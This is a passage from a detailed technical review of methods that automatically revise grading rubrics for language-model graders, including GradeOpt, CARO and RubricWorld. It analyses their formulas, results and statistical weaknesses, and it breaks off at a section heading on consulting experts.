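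The gains in the operating systems course may also be too high. Each question had only 40 answers, and the account of the experiment doesn't mention keeping the sampled answers out of the test.

### How GradeOpt revises a rubric

Chu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization*, built their system, GradeOpt, around the grader's errors. It gives GPT-4o three jobs, each with its own prompt:

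- The **grader** scores an answer and explains its reasoning.
- The **reflector** reads a set of wrongly graded answers, explains each mistake and suggests a rule to prevent it.
- The **refiner** adds, edits or deletes rules on the basis of these suggestions.

The prompt for the grader contains the question, the key concept it tests, the scoring rubric and a list of "adaptation rules." GradeOpt revises only the adaptation rules. It leaves the other three parts as experts wrote them, because even a small edit could distort what they intended.

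In one question, teachers describe what a student probably understands about the heights of objects and the lengths of their shadows. A teacher answered that the proportions were equal because the time and the angle of the sun were the same. The experts gave this answer 2 points, but the grader gave it 1. The reflector suggested that such an explanation should earn 2 points "even if it lacks specific evidence from the student's work." The refiner made this a rule and added the teacher's whole answer as an example. GradeOpt's revised prompts therefore contain graded examples as well as written criteria.

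The revision leaves the experts' text intact, so deleting the added rules restores the original rubric. But the added rules might still conflict with that text. The rubric reserves 2 points for a clear and explicit analysis, and some experts might not find one in that teacher's sentence.

GradeOpt also explores several revisions at once, using beam search. In each outer round, the grader scores 64 answers with each of the current sets of rules. The reflector and refiner then work on random groups of eight errors, producing several new sets of rules from each current one. The program tests these on validation answers, keeps the best four and revises them again. The search runs for up to five outer rounds, with three inner rounds each, and stops early if the results no longer improve. Because the program keeps four versions, a revision that looks mediocre at first can still lead to a better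 one.

The validation set contains only a tenth of the answers, or about 25 per question, so a single answer changes the measured accuracy by 4 percentage points. The search can therefore go wrong by chance, as it can with GUIDE.

### The choice of hard answers

GradeOpt draws half of each batch at random and devotes the other half to answers that are hard to grade. To find them, it uses a measure called misconfidence, which compares the probability the grader assigns to the most likely wrong score with the probability it assigns to the human score:

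ψ = max<sub>ŷ≠y</sub> log P(ŷ) / log P(y)

Here y is the human score and ŷ is any other score. The program takes the answers with the highest ψ in the current batch and searches the training answers for similar ones to include in the next. Chu and colleagues describe a large ψ as a sign that the grader is confidently wrong. The printed formula does the reverse, as the third column shows:

| Probability of the human score | Probability of the likeliest wrong score | ψ as printed | Ratio without logarithms |
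|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 21.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.79 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 9.00 |

The logarithm of a probability is negative and gets closer to zero as the probability rises. So when the wrong score becomes more likely, the top of the fraction shrinks toward zero while the bottom grows in size. ψ is above 1 for every answer the grader would get right and below 1 for every answer it would get wrong. A program that followed the formula would pick the easiest answers first. Dividing the probabilities themselves, as in the last column, gives the intended order.

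*Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization* repeats the ratio for wrongly graded answers and takes its absolute value. Taking the absolute value makes no difference, because a ratio of two negative numbers is already positive.

On the one question used to test it, choosing answers by misconfidence gave better results than choosing at random. It always found the best rules in three rounds, while random choice took two to four. The code may use a different formula from the printed one. If it doesn't, the benefit may come from showing the reflector similar answers in successive rounds, or from chance.

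### What GradeOpt achieved

Chu and colleagues tested GradeOpt on teachers' answers to eight questions about mathematics teaching, scored 0, 1 or 2, and on 252 high-school students' answers to 11 items from a physical science course, each graded pass or fail. They compared GradeOpt with APO, an earlier general-purpose method by Pryzant and colleagues (2023) that uses the same basic loop. GPT-4o was the grader throughout. The table gives averages over the questions or items.

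| Rubric | Teachers: accuracy | Teachers: QWK | Students: accuracy | Students: Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Revised by the 2023 method | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Revised by GradeOpt | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

On the teachers' answers, the basic loop accounts for 13 of the 16 percentage points gained. GradeOpt graded about 12 more of the 383 test answers correctly than the older method did. That difference could be due to chance, although GradeOpt was at least as accurate on every question. On one physics item, GradeOpt raised accuracy from 47% to 78%, but giving every answer the most common score would have been right 92% of the time.

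A more demanding test used answers from new teachers, more than 1,200 for each of two questions. On the first question, the revised rubric raised accuracy from 0.67 to 0.70, compared with 0.85 to 0.92 in the original test. On the second, it raised accuracy from 0.75 to 0.82, compared with 0.72 to 0.91 originally. Both gains were less than half the size of those in the original test.

GradeOpt checks for this problem before anyone grades the new answers by hand. It averages the logarithm of the probability that the grader assigns to its chosen score. If the average is lower for the new answers than for the training answers, the program continues revising the rubric with more human-graded answers. The training average was −0.20, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.82. The first question averaged −0.22 (0.80) and failed the check, while the second averaged −0.16 (0.85) and passed.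 After further revision with 100 new human-graded answers, accuracy on the first question rose from 0.70 to 0.78.

The check was right about the first question, but two questions are too few to show that it works. The difference between 0.82 and 0.80 is tiny, and the original rubric also did much worse on the new answers to that question, so the check may be detecting harder answers rather than unsuitable rules. It would also miss a bad rule that the grader applies with confidence. A teacher can check more reliably by grading a few dozen of the new answers.

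### Starting from one sentence

The loop may not need a detailed rubric at the start if it can find the right criteria in scored answers. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise*, Harada, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tested this on essays. They started with either the official human rubric, a shortened version of it, or a single sentence telling the model to rate the response from 1 to 6 based on its content.

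Each run used 200 human-scored essays, 100 for finding errors and 100 for validation. In each of ten rounds, the model graded ten essays, read its own rationales alongside the human scores and wrote a new rubric. Unlike GradeOpt, this method can replace the whole rubric and revises only one version at a time.

The table gives the QWK on held-out essays before and after revision. School students wrote the ASAP essays, and learners of English wrote the TOEFL11 essays, which have three score levels. Harada and colleagues do not say which of their models produced these figures.

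| Starting rubric | ASAP, before | ASAP, after | TOEFL11, before | TOEFL11, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed human rubric | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Shortened human rubric | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| One sentence | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

After revision, the one-sentence rubric beat the unrevised human rubric on both sets. It also did slightly better than the revised human rubric on ASAP and clearly better on TOEFL11, where revision had made the human rubric marginally worse. Still, a QWK of 0.48 is far below the 0.70 that testing organizations generally accept.

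The benefit of revision depended on the model. Harada and colleagues compared revised rubrics with the human rubric for GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Next-80B. Revision helped four of the five models on ASAP, where the largest gain was 0.47, but only two on TOEFL11, where the largest gain was 0.19. The experiments with Qwen cost about $25, so the 200 human scores are likely to be the main expense.

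A later experiment with newer models and short answers supports the finding. In *Learnable Assessment Skills for LLM-based Automated Scoring*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-9B write rubrics and grade with them, while the stronger GPT-5.4 Thinking diagnosed the errors. Their loop revises the instructions for writing a rubric instead of the rubric itself. In one version, these instructions began as a single sentence: "Generate a scoring rubric for the test item."

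Averaged over ten ASAP questions, QWK was 0.49 without a rubric and 0.45 with the rubric written from that sentence. Revising the instructions raised it to 0.62, compared with 0.55 for the experts' rubric. More detailed starting instructions gave no clear advantage after revision. On one question, the average QWK from three starting points ranged from 0.09 to 0.32 before revision, but only from 0.58 to 0.61 afterwards.

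These results apply to questions with many scored answers. Wang and colleagues had more than a thousand per question, although most runs stopped after three to seven batches of about 100. A teacher without many scored answers still has to write a good rubric.

### Adding and pruning criteria without human scores

A program can also revise a rubric without human scores if it has another way to tell good answers from bad ones. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) does this using replies from a strong and a weak language model. The system writes rubrics for judging AI replies, not student work, but its method of adding and removing criteria could suit either.

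For each task, Rubricon has GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics. GPT-5 mini then applies every criterion to sample replies from GPT-5.1 and from Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. Each criterion c gets a value called its edge:

e(c) = share of strong-model replies that meet c − share of weak-model replies that meet c

A criterion met by four of five strong replies and one of three weak ones has an edge of 0.47. If every reply meets it, the edge is 0, and a negative edge suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing. Rubricon starts with the draft that has the highest average edge and adds criteria in four ways:

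- It takes useful criteria from the other four drafts.
- It checks whether the rubric covers every requirement in the task.
- It writes deliberately bad replies and turns faults that the rubric overlooks into new criteria.
- It writes a reply intended to meet every criterion, then looks for anything important that is still missing.

It then removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10 and any that an evasive or weak reply could satisfy. The adding and removing can start again from the revised rubric.

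To measure agreement with experts, Tkachenko and colleagues scored eight new replies to each task with both the generated rubric and an expert's rubric. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, averaged over four collections of tasks, was 0.36 for the first draft, 0.41 after one round of revision and 0.43 after two. The best competing method reached 0.39. Pruning seems to matter, because simply combining all five drafts gave 0.40 with 103 criteria per rubric, while Rubricon used 32.

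At a correlation of 0.43, the two rankings still differ in many places. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) found that ranking different, equally reasonable sets of replies gave different correlations. When GPT-5 mini applied experts' own criteria, its decisions agreed with theirs at a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, so some of the disagreement comes from the grader rather than the generated rubric.

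Comparing a strong model's replies with a weak model's has a serious weakness when the rubric is for a course. The replies differ in style, length and detail as well as correctness, and a student's correct answer may resemble neither. Comparing answers that a teacher scored high and low would be safer, but it would require human scores again. Without them, the program has no evidence of how strictly the course is graded.

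### A clearer standard or local habits

A revised rubric may agree better with human scores because it states the standard more clearly. The rule about the spoons does this, since most science teachers would accept it and could use it themselves. Other rules may record the habits of the people who scored the answers, or compensate for quirks of one model. All three kinds of rule can raise accuracy on held-out answers, because those answers usually come from the same class and are scored by the same people and the same model.

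GradeOpt's reflector treats every human score as correct, so its rules, like GUIDE's rationales, may justify a human mistake. Asking the person who gave the score would show whether it was a mistake, and some systems do ask experts such questions, as a later section describes.

Some revisions clearly adapt the rubric to the model more than they change the standard. The revised rubrics of Harada and colleagues put key phrases in bold, which doesn't change what a good essay is. They also end with a summary table and contain rules such as "if X is observed, assign score s." Wang and colleagues likewise attribute their gains to rubrics that suit language models better rather than to "objectively superior rubrics." On 4 of their 10 questions, the experts' rubric gave a lower QWK than no rubric. It uses phrases such as "a thoughtful and thorough examination of the text," which experienced human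 graders can interpret but the small Qwen model apparently could not.

The human graders' habits are harder to identify. The smaller gains with GradeOpt's new teachers suggest that some rules fitted the first set of answers too closely, but they don't show whether those rules reflected the graders or the kinds of answers they saw. A direct test would be to have people who had not scored the original answers use the revised rubric. If they agreed with one another more often than when using the old rubric, the revision would have clarified the standard. If they rejected some of the rules, it would have recorded the original graders' habits.

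Students prepare with the published rubric, so deducting points under added rules they have never seen would be unfair. A teacher should either publish the new rules or limit them to interpreting the published rubric.

### Using the rubric with another model

The same revision method helps some models much more than others. *RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran GradeOpt separately for three graders. Three of these four researchers had also worked on GradeOpt. The table gives the percentage of scores that exactly matched the human scores.

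| Grader | Short answers, original rubric | Short answers, GradeOpt | Essays, original rubric | Essays, GradeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.4 | 54.2 | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| QwQ 32B | 68.2 | 70.1 | 22.2 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 73.4 | 82.9 | 18.2 | 21.8 |

GPT-5 mini gained almost 10 points on the short answers, while Llama lost a little on both sets. The essay results are poor for every model, since random guessing on that six-point scale would be right about 17% of the time. Each grader had a rubric revised for it, so the table doesn't show how well a rubric revised for one model works for another.

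A direct test would revise a rubric for one grader, give it to a second and grade the same held-out student answers. The closest experiments come from other tasks, and their results are mixed:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved optimized prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one statement follows from another. On average, a prompt made for a different model lowered accuracy by 1.4%.
- *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on five reasoning tasks. They usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 too, but less, and sometimes they did harm.
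- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved prompts among eight models. One prompt improved all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, made five of the other seven worse.
- *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro predict which images people prefer. It was right 75.9% of the time without a rubric, 77.5% with one by the small Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3% with one by GPT-5 and 79.2% with its own.

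The image experiment is the most similar to grading, and about half or more of its gain remained when another model wrote the rubric. Criteria that describe the task probably transfer better than instructions that correct one model's mistakes. The chess result is a reason not to choose a prompt by its gain on a single model, since a large gain may come from fixing a problem that other models don't have.

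Teachers will face this problem whenever a provider replaces a model. They should keep the original rubric, the added rules and a set of held-out answers, then have the new model grade those answers with and without the added rules. If the rules no longer help, teachers can drop them and revise the original rubric again.

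## Rubric revisions that correct some scores and spoil others

The revised rubric for the spoon question corrected four scores and spoiled one, which raised the number of correct scores from 13 to 16 out of 20. A revision that corrected all seven wrong scores and spoiled four right ones would also have reached 16. The program would have treated the two revisions as equally good, although the second changes 11 of the 20 students' scores.

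The total score often changes little even when many individual answers change between right and wrong. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 Mini on five kinds of task, none of them grading. One task had 49 test questions about whether a statement counts as hearsay in American law. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the new prompt corrected seven answers and spoiled six, raising the total from 35 to 36. For GPT-4o mini, it corrected eight and spoiled nine, lowering the total from 35 to 34.

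When Mitra and Mahmud ran the same prompt twice on 42 instruction-following questions, one outcome changed. Editing the prompt changed ten outcomes on the same questions, so chance probably explains only a small part of those changes.

### Correction and degradation at a score boundary

Pu and colleagues, whose RubricWorld system appears below, measure the good and the harm of an edit separately. They treat each score as a series of yes-or-no decisions at score boundaries, which are the lines between neighboring scores. On a scale from 1 to 6, the decision at the 3|4 boundary is whether an answer deserves more than a 3. For each boundary b, an edit has two rates:

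C<sub>b</sub> (correction) = wrong decisions the edit makes right / all decisions that were wrong before

D<sub>b</sub> (degradation) = right decisions the edit makes wrong / all decisions that were right before

Suppose the grader makes 100 decisions at one boundary and gets 20 wrong. An edit corrects 6 of the 20 wrong decisions and spoils 2 of the 80 right ones. Correction is 0.30, degradation is 0.025, and accuracy rises from 80% to 84%. Another edit could correct 16 and spoil 12. Correction would then be 0.80 and degradation 0.15, but accuracy would still be 84%.

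The two rates have different denominators, so what an edit is worth depends on how good the grader already is. If a is the accuracy before the edit,

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × C − a × D

If a grader is 80% accurate, a rubric revision that corrects 30% of its wrong scores and spoils 2.5% of its right ones raises accuracy by 4 points. At 95% accuracy, the same rates lower it by about 1 point, because there are few wrong scores left to correct and many right ones to spoil. Late revisions therefore need to be much more precise than early ones.

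Checking each boundary separately also shows changes that don't affect exact accuracy. If an answer deserves a 3 and an edit moves the grader's score from 2 to 4, the score is wrong before and after. But the edit has corrected the decision at 2|3 and spoiled the one at 3|4, which suggests the new rule is too generous.

### Repairing one kind of error at a time

One reason revisions do harm is that a batch of errors may call for opposite changes. Three of the four misgraded spoon answers needed a more generous rubric and the fourth a stricter one. A careful writer can meet both needs in one rule, but a model faced with eight unrelated errors may write something vague, such as "consider the student's overall understanding," or add two rules that contradict each other. Chu and colleagues call this rule dilution. Their remedy is CARO (Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization), from the same group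 that built GradeOpt. It sorts errors by which score the grader mistook for which:

1. The grader scores a batch of answers, and the program counts each kind of mix-up, such as giving a 1 to answers that deserve a 2.
2. The program picks up to four of the most frequent mix-ups.
3. For each one, a language model reads the misgraded answers and the grader's rationales, along with correctly graded answers at both scores about which the grader was unsure. It diagnoses the cause and considers whether a fix would create other errors.
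4. A model writes a separate rule for each mix-up, and also a combined set of rules that gives priority to the most frequent one.
5. The program adds each rule, and the combined set, to copies of the current rubric. It keeps the best four versions by Cohen's kappa, with a bonus for covering different mix-ups.
6. After up to six rounds, the program picks the final version by its kappa on validation answers.

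One test question is about how a peregrine falcon sees a pigeon. A full answer has four steps: light travels to the pigeon, reflects off it and enters the falcon's eyes, and the brain processes the image. An answer with one or two steps earns 2 points out of 4, and one with no accurate step earns 1 or 0. With the original rubric, the grader gave 24 answers a 1 when they deserved a 2, because it penalized the missing steps instead of crediting the ones that were there. CARO added a rule giving 2 points for at least one correct step. That cut the 24 errors to 4, but the grader now gave 9 answers a 2 when they deserved a 1. A second rule, which kept vague statements about "seeing" at 1 point, reduced the new errors from 9 to 5 without bringing back the earlier ones.

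Chu and colleagues tested CARO with GPT-4o-mini on 11 yes-or-no physics items (252 answers) and eight teacher-education tasks, as in the tests of GradeOpt. They also tested it on EIR, a private collection of five questions with 199 to 434 answers each. They describe EIR as elementary-school science, but Pu and colleagues, who use what appear to be the same five questions, attribute the answers to teachers. The table gives accuracy on held-out answers, followed by Cohen's kappa, averaged over three runs.

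| Rubric | Physics | Teacher education | EIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 (0.25) | 0.51 (0.27) | 0.44 (0.14) |
| Revised by GradeOpt | 0.75 (0.43) | 0.65 (0.44) | 0.71 (0.54) |
| Revised by CARO | 0.90 (0.55) | 0.72 (0.53) | 0.73 (0.59) |

CARO had a higher kappa than GradeOpt on 23 of the 24 items and tasks. Each test set has only about 40 to 87 answers, so this consistency is better evidence than any single kappa. CARO also cost about $2 per task, compared with $5 for GradeOpt.

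CARO's 15-point lead over GradeOpt in physics is less impressive than it looks, because about 6 of those points come from item 9. On that item, accuracy was 0.27 with GradeOpt and 0.90 with CARO, but kappa was near zero with both (0.01 and −0.02). The grader had apparently learned to give the more common score and could not tell the two kinds of answer apart.

It is harder to tell whether the gains come from separating the errors, because CARO also differs from GradeOpt in the correct answers it shows the model and in how it selects rubrics. The most direct evidence is that a rule for a single mix-up beat the combined set in 93% of the final rubrics. But each round includes only one combined set and up to four single rules (two for a yes-or-no item, which has two possible mix-ups). If every candidate were equally good, single rules would still win about 74% of the time. The result favors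 repairing errors separately, but less strongly than the 93% suggests.

Chu and colleagues also attribute GradeOpt's unsteady progress on one physics item to mixed errors. Accuracy on that item fell from 0.55 to 0.51 in one run and from 0.63 to 0.59 in another. A fifth of the 252 answers were held out, so each drop amounts to two answers and could easily be chance.

### Predicting an edit's effect before testing it

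CARO uses a language model to predict the side effects of a rule. RubricWorld, a later system, trains a small statistical model to predict them from the measured effects of earlier edits.

In each round, the program groups the grader's errors by boundary and direction. One group might be essays placed above the 3|4 boundary that belong below it. The program picks the largest group, and a language model proposes five small edits to the rubric. If the grader is too generous at 3|4, an edit might require students to explain how their evidence supports their position, when a list of examples used to be enough.

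The predictor then estimates the correction and degradation rates of each edit at every boundary:

predicted rates = σ(W a + c + U[(A a) ⊙ (B h)])

Here, a is an embedding of the edit and its target, and h describes the current rubric, the effects of past edits and the grader's current errors. The program learns W, c, U, A and B from measured edits, and σ keeps each prediction between 0 and 1. W a + c is the edit's usual effect. The rest of the formula multiplies features of the edit element by element (⊙) with features of the current situation, so the same edit can have different predicted effects under different rubrics.

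Five versions of the predictor make separate estimates, and the program penalizes edits on which they disagree. Among the edits expected to spoil no more than 8% of right decisions at any boundary, it selects the one with the highest predicted correction. The grader scores the training answers with and without this edit, and the program adds the measured effect to the predictor's training data even if it later rejects the edit.

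An edit's effect depends on the current rubric because rules interact. In an example from Pu and colleagues, the same edit follows two different earlier changes to an essay rubric. After the first change, the edit corrects 41 scores and spoils 10, raising accuracy from 27.4% to 33.6%. After the second, it corrects 7 and spoils 23, lowering accuracy from 28.6% to 25.4%. A rule that demands explained evidence could improve a lenient rubric but make an already strict one too harsh.

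Pu and colleagues label the example as illustrative, and it may not come from an actual run. Its percentages imply 500 answers, a number that matches none of the sample sizes they list for training and validation. The example also can't show how often edits interact this strongly.

Rubrics the predictor has not encountered are a better test of it. On these, adding the current rubric, past effects and present errors to its inputs reduced its average error from 39.1 to 24.6 percentage points for correction, and from 34.5 to 19.8 points for degradation. An average error of about 20 points is still too large to reliably distinguish an edit that spoils 3% of right decisions from one that spoils 12%, so choosing between edits depends mainly on the later test on fresh answers.

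### Results, and where the older methods did better

Pu and colleagues compared RubricWorld with GradeOpt and APO on EIR, ASAP 2.0 (school essays scored from 1 to 6), and one science question from the ASAP short-answer collection (scored from 0 to 3). The graders were Llama 3.1 8B and QwQ 32B, both from 2024, and GPT-5 mini from 2025. The table gives exact accuracy in percent, followed by QWK.

| Answers | Grader | Original rubric | APO | GradeOpt | RubricWorld |
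|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIR | Llama 3.1 8B | 55.4 (0.54) | 61.4 (0.60) | 54.2 (0.56) | 64.9 (0.63) |
| EIR | QwQ 32B | 68.2 (0.67) | 75.3 (0.72) | 70.1 (0.70) | 73.9 (0.74) |
| EIR | GPT-5 mini | 73.4 (0.73) | 77.3 (0.77) | 82.9 (0.83) | 81.2 (0.81) |
| Essays | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.5 (0.06) | 15.5 (0.09) | 10.5 (0.07) | 34.9 (0.33) |
| Essays | QwQ 32B | 22.2 (0.18) | 31.4 (0.28) | 28.6 (0.22) | 38.9 (0.37) |
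| Essays | GPT-5 mini | 18.2 (0.14) | 24.1 (0.21) | 21.8 (0.15) | 46.7 (0.45) |
| Science question | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 (0.01) | 21.5 (0.09) | 33.1 (0.09) | 29.5 (0.09) |
| Science question | QwQ 32B | 14.2 (0.11) | 26.8 (0.14) | 33.5 (0.17) | 34.1 (0.22) |
| Science question | GPT-5 mini | 7.8 (0.05) | 27.6 (0.14) | 35.2 (0.15) | 39.2 (0.20) |

RubricWorld was far ahead on the essays with every grader. The results were much closer on EIR, where the graders worked reasonably well from the start. GradeOpt did better there with GPT-5 mini, but its lead of 1.8 points amounts to two or three of the 139 test answers. APO had the higher accuracy on EIR with QwQ, and GradeOpt had the higher accuracy on the science question with Llama.

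Some of the starting accuracies are too low for misunderstanding the rubric to be the only cause. Random guessing on a four-score scale is right 25% of the time, but GPT-5 mini was right on only 7.8% of answers to the science question, and Llama on 2%, or 5 of 251. The models may have been given the wrong scale or lacked information about the experiment, or the program may have failed to read their scores, but it is hard to know because Pu and colleagues print only their essay rubric.

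Results from other work on the same question also suggest a faulty setup. In *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025), GPT-4.1 reached a QWK of 0.69 with a rubric and ten graded examples per score, and two human graders reached 0.95 with each other. GPT-5 mini reached only 0.05 with the original rubric, 0.02 with graded examples and 0.20 after RubricWorld's revisions. Differences in models and test answers can hardly explain so wide a gap. An edit that made the grader use the right scale could produce much of the reported gain.

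A grader that always gave the most common score would be right on 31% of answers to the science question and 37% of the essays. On the essays, only RubricWorld beat this baseline, and only with QwQ and GPT-5 mini. Its QWK of 0.45 with GPT-5 mini shows that the grader learned to tell better essays from worse ones. But RubricWorld's largest gains came with graders that were initially less accurate than the baseline. The EIR results better indicate what RubricWorld would add to a working system, and they show no clear advantage for it with the two stronger graders.

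The predictor's contribution is also puzzling. When Pu and colleagues replaced it with direct measurement of the candidate edits and kept everything else the same, average accuracy on the essays fell from 40.2% to 27.3%. A measured effect should be a better guide than a prediction with errors of 20 points or more. The predictor did not save tokens either, since the full system had used 8.32 million after 20 rounds, compared with 8.15 million for direct measurement.

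### Whether the acceptance test can work as described

After the predictor selects an edit, RubricWorld tests it on answers that weren't used in earlier rounds. The edit must correct at least 80% of the wrong decisions at its target boundary and spoil no more than 8% of the right ones at each protected boundary. The program applies these limits to the lower confidence bound on the correction rate and the upper confidence bound on the degradation rate, not just to the observed rates. Correcting 16 of 20 wrong decisions (80%), for example, would fail because the lower bound is only about 0.53.

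The 0.80 threshold seems hard to reconcile with the edits the predictor selected for GPT-5 mini on the essays, which corrected 16.2% of their target errors on average. The 16.2% comes from the training answers and includes edits that the program then rejected, whereas the threshold applies only to accepted edits, on fresh answers. Even so, with an average of 16.2%, at most a fifth of the edits can have corrected 80% or more of their target errors. In a run of five rounds, that is about one edit, which would have had to produce nearly all of the rise in accuracy from 18.2% to 46.7%.

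The sample sizes also raise doubt about whether the experiment followed the published rule. Pu and colleagues calculate that, with three boundaries to protect and a 5% chance of error, a round needs at least 73 fresh answers, even if the edit corrects all 20 wrong decisions and spoils none of the 53 right ones. With one boundary, the same formula gives 62. The largest EIR question has 434 answers. Setting aside 44 for the final test and 150 for training and tuning the predictor leaves 240, or 48 for each of five rounds. Under the published rule, with equal rounds and a 5% error rate, no edit could have passed on any EIR question, yet accuracy rose by 6 to 9 points. The experiment must have used a looser rule, unequal rounds or some answers more than once. Pu and colleagues do not report how many edits passed or how many answers each test used.

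They did compare three ways of deciding whether to accept an edit, using GPT-5 mini on the essays:

| Rule for accepting an edit | QWK | Right decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction is favorable | 0.412 | 14.2% |
| The measured rates are good enough | 0.460 | 7.8% |
| The confidence bounds are good enough | 0.451 | 3.2% |

Measuring an edit's effect before accepting it is clearly better than relying on a prediction of its effect. The strictest rule lowers QWK by 0.009, less than the variation between runs, and more than halves the number of correct scores that become wrong. That makes it a good choice for a course that has already returned some grades, because a student whose correct score becomes wrong has a legitimate complaint.

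### Overfitting to a small graded sample

Testing helps less when many edits are tested on the same answers. Suppose 20 edits are all useless, and each changes four scores out of 25, with every change equally likely to be right or wrong. The chance that all four of an edit's changes are right is 1 in 16, and the chance that at least one of the 20 edits does this well is about 72%. That edit will appear to raise accuracy by 16 points, but the gain will disappear on new answers.

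Harada and colleagues reused the same validation essays in every round and kept a new rubric only if it did better on them, so the validation result could never fall. But revision did not help most of their models on held-out TOEFL11 essays.

Studies of other tasks show how far the two results can drift apart:

- In 17 runs by Mitra and Mahmud, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation questions and 5.2 points on held-out ones. In a separate experiment, a revised prompt answered 73.4% of 64 questions correctly when GPT-5 had not seen them, and 95.3% when they had guided the revisions.
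- In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied on a development set of 24 examples but differed by more than 8 points on 120 held-out ones.
- In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a gain of 15.6 points on the answers used for selection became a loss of 3.2 points on held-out ones.
- In *MAGE* (2026), prompts tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0%, far below the 62.4% of the original prompt.

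Rules can also cause overfitting. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STEVE*, repeatedly revised a prompt to fix difficult cases in a reasoning task. Accuracy rose to 88.9%, but after 12 steps it had fallen to 73.2%, and the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens. Instructions written for the hardest cases interfered with the easy ones. A grading rubric that gains a rule for every unusual answer could likewise become less accurate on ordinary answers.

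To guard against this, they test each edit on 20 examples that the original prompt handled correctly, and accept it only if the gain on difficult cases clearly outweighs any loss on these. Twenty is a small sample. An edit that spoils 5% of correct scores would spoil none of the 20 about 36% of the time.

It is unclear how much such a test helps. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) found that testing edits before accepting them significantly improved results when the program had five candidates to choose from (p = 0.0014), but not when it had only one (p = 0.44). Most of the benefit came from having more candidates, and little from blocking bad ones. With more candidates, it is also more likely that one scores well by luck, so the final rubric still needs a test on held-out answers.

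A teacher with 60 graded answers to spare could use 30 to decide which revisions to keep and save the other 30 for a single test of the final rubric. Even if that rubric spoils none of 30 correct scores, the true rate of spoiled scores could be nearly 10%, so the test can rule out only serious harm. The changed scores will usually be few enough for the teacher to read the answers and see whether the new rule or the human score was wrong, which the rates don't show.

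## What human graders contribute besides scores

A teacher needs to know what a rubric should reward to judge whether revising it has improved a score. In the methods described so far, people mainly provide scores, but they can also explain what a rubric means and decide what standard it should set.

Suppose a geography rubric gives a point for "a physical cause of the flood," and a student writes that a dam broke. A human grader scores this answer 0 and explains that "physical" means natural, as in heavy rain or melting snow. The model can then use that explanation to grade another student's answer, which blames a blocked drain. A third student writes that farmers had cut down the forest, so the rain ran off faster. If the person who wrote the rubric never thought about such an answer, there is no intended meaning to explain, and the instructor has to decide whether it earns the point.

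Qualified people disagree about what deserves credit in an answer. *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Henderson and colleagues in which 30 people graded answers from an introductory calculus exam. Two of the answers tested whether the graders valued good reasoning or correctness more. Twelve graders gave the first answer a higher grade than the second, 13 gave it a lower grade, and 5 graded the two equally. Explaining the mathematics would not settle this kind of disagreement.

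Instructors also have to decide how strict the grading should be. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven models graded student projects on 22 rubric items worth 100 points in total. On 56 projects, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 41 points below the teaching assistants, GPT-6 Sol 48 below, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 10 below. Yet Opus 5.5's marks correlated most strongly with the assistants' marks, at 0.74. The models used a slightly modified rubric and had no report on how the code ran, which may explain part of the gap. A few scored projects would be enough to bring a model's marks to the assistants' level, but the instructor first has to decide whether that level is right.

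### Why scores may not reveal what a term means

In mathematics education, "unitizing" means treating a group of objects as one thing that can itself be counted, as when a child sees 36 eggs as three dozens. If a rubric gives pupils a point for unitizing, the grader might take the word to mean any kind of grouping.

| Pupil's answer | Score if any grouping counts | Score under the specialist meaning |
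|---|---|---|
| "There are 3 dozens." | 1 | 1 |
| "I counted 1, 2, 3, all the way to 36." | 0 | 0 |
| "I put the eggs in rows of twelve and then counted every egg." | 1 | 0 |

Human scores for the first two answers fit both meanings, so they can't reveal the mistake. A small graded sample may not include an answer like the third. Even if it does, a model that has to explain the human score of 0 may attribute it to the slowness of counting every egg. An expert could settle the matter for every later answer by saying whether arranging objects in equal groups counts as unitizing.

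Statistics calculated from scores can also miss a vague criterion. *Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (2024) describes an attempt to improve a rubric with the statistical methods that test designers use to find faulty questions. With the refined rubric, the model agreed slightly less with the teaching assistant. Two rubric items required students to "correctly explain" something but gave no example of a correct explanation, and the statistics flagged neither. They also missed errors made in copying the teaching assistant's solution into the rubric. A physicist reading the rubric would probably have noticed both problems.

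The same score can mean different things to different people. Messer and colleagues cite Rinne's research on undergraduate dissertations, in which examiners gave the same grade for different reasons and could give different grades even when they judged the quality to be the same.

### Asking an expert about the rubric

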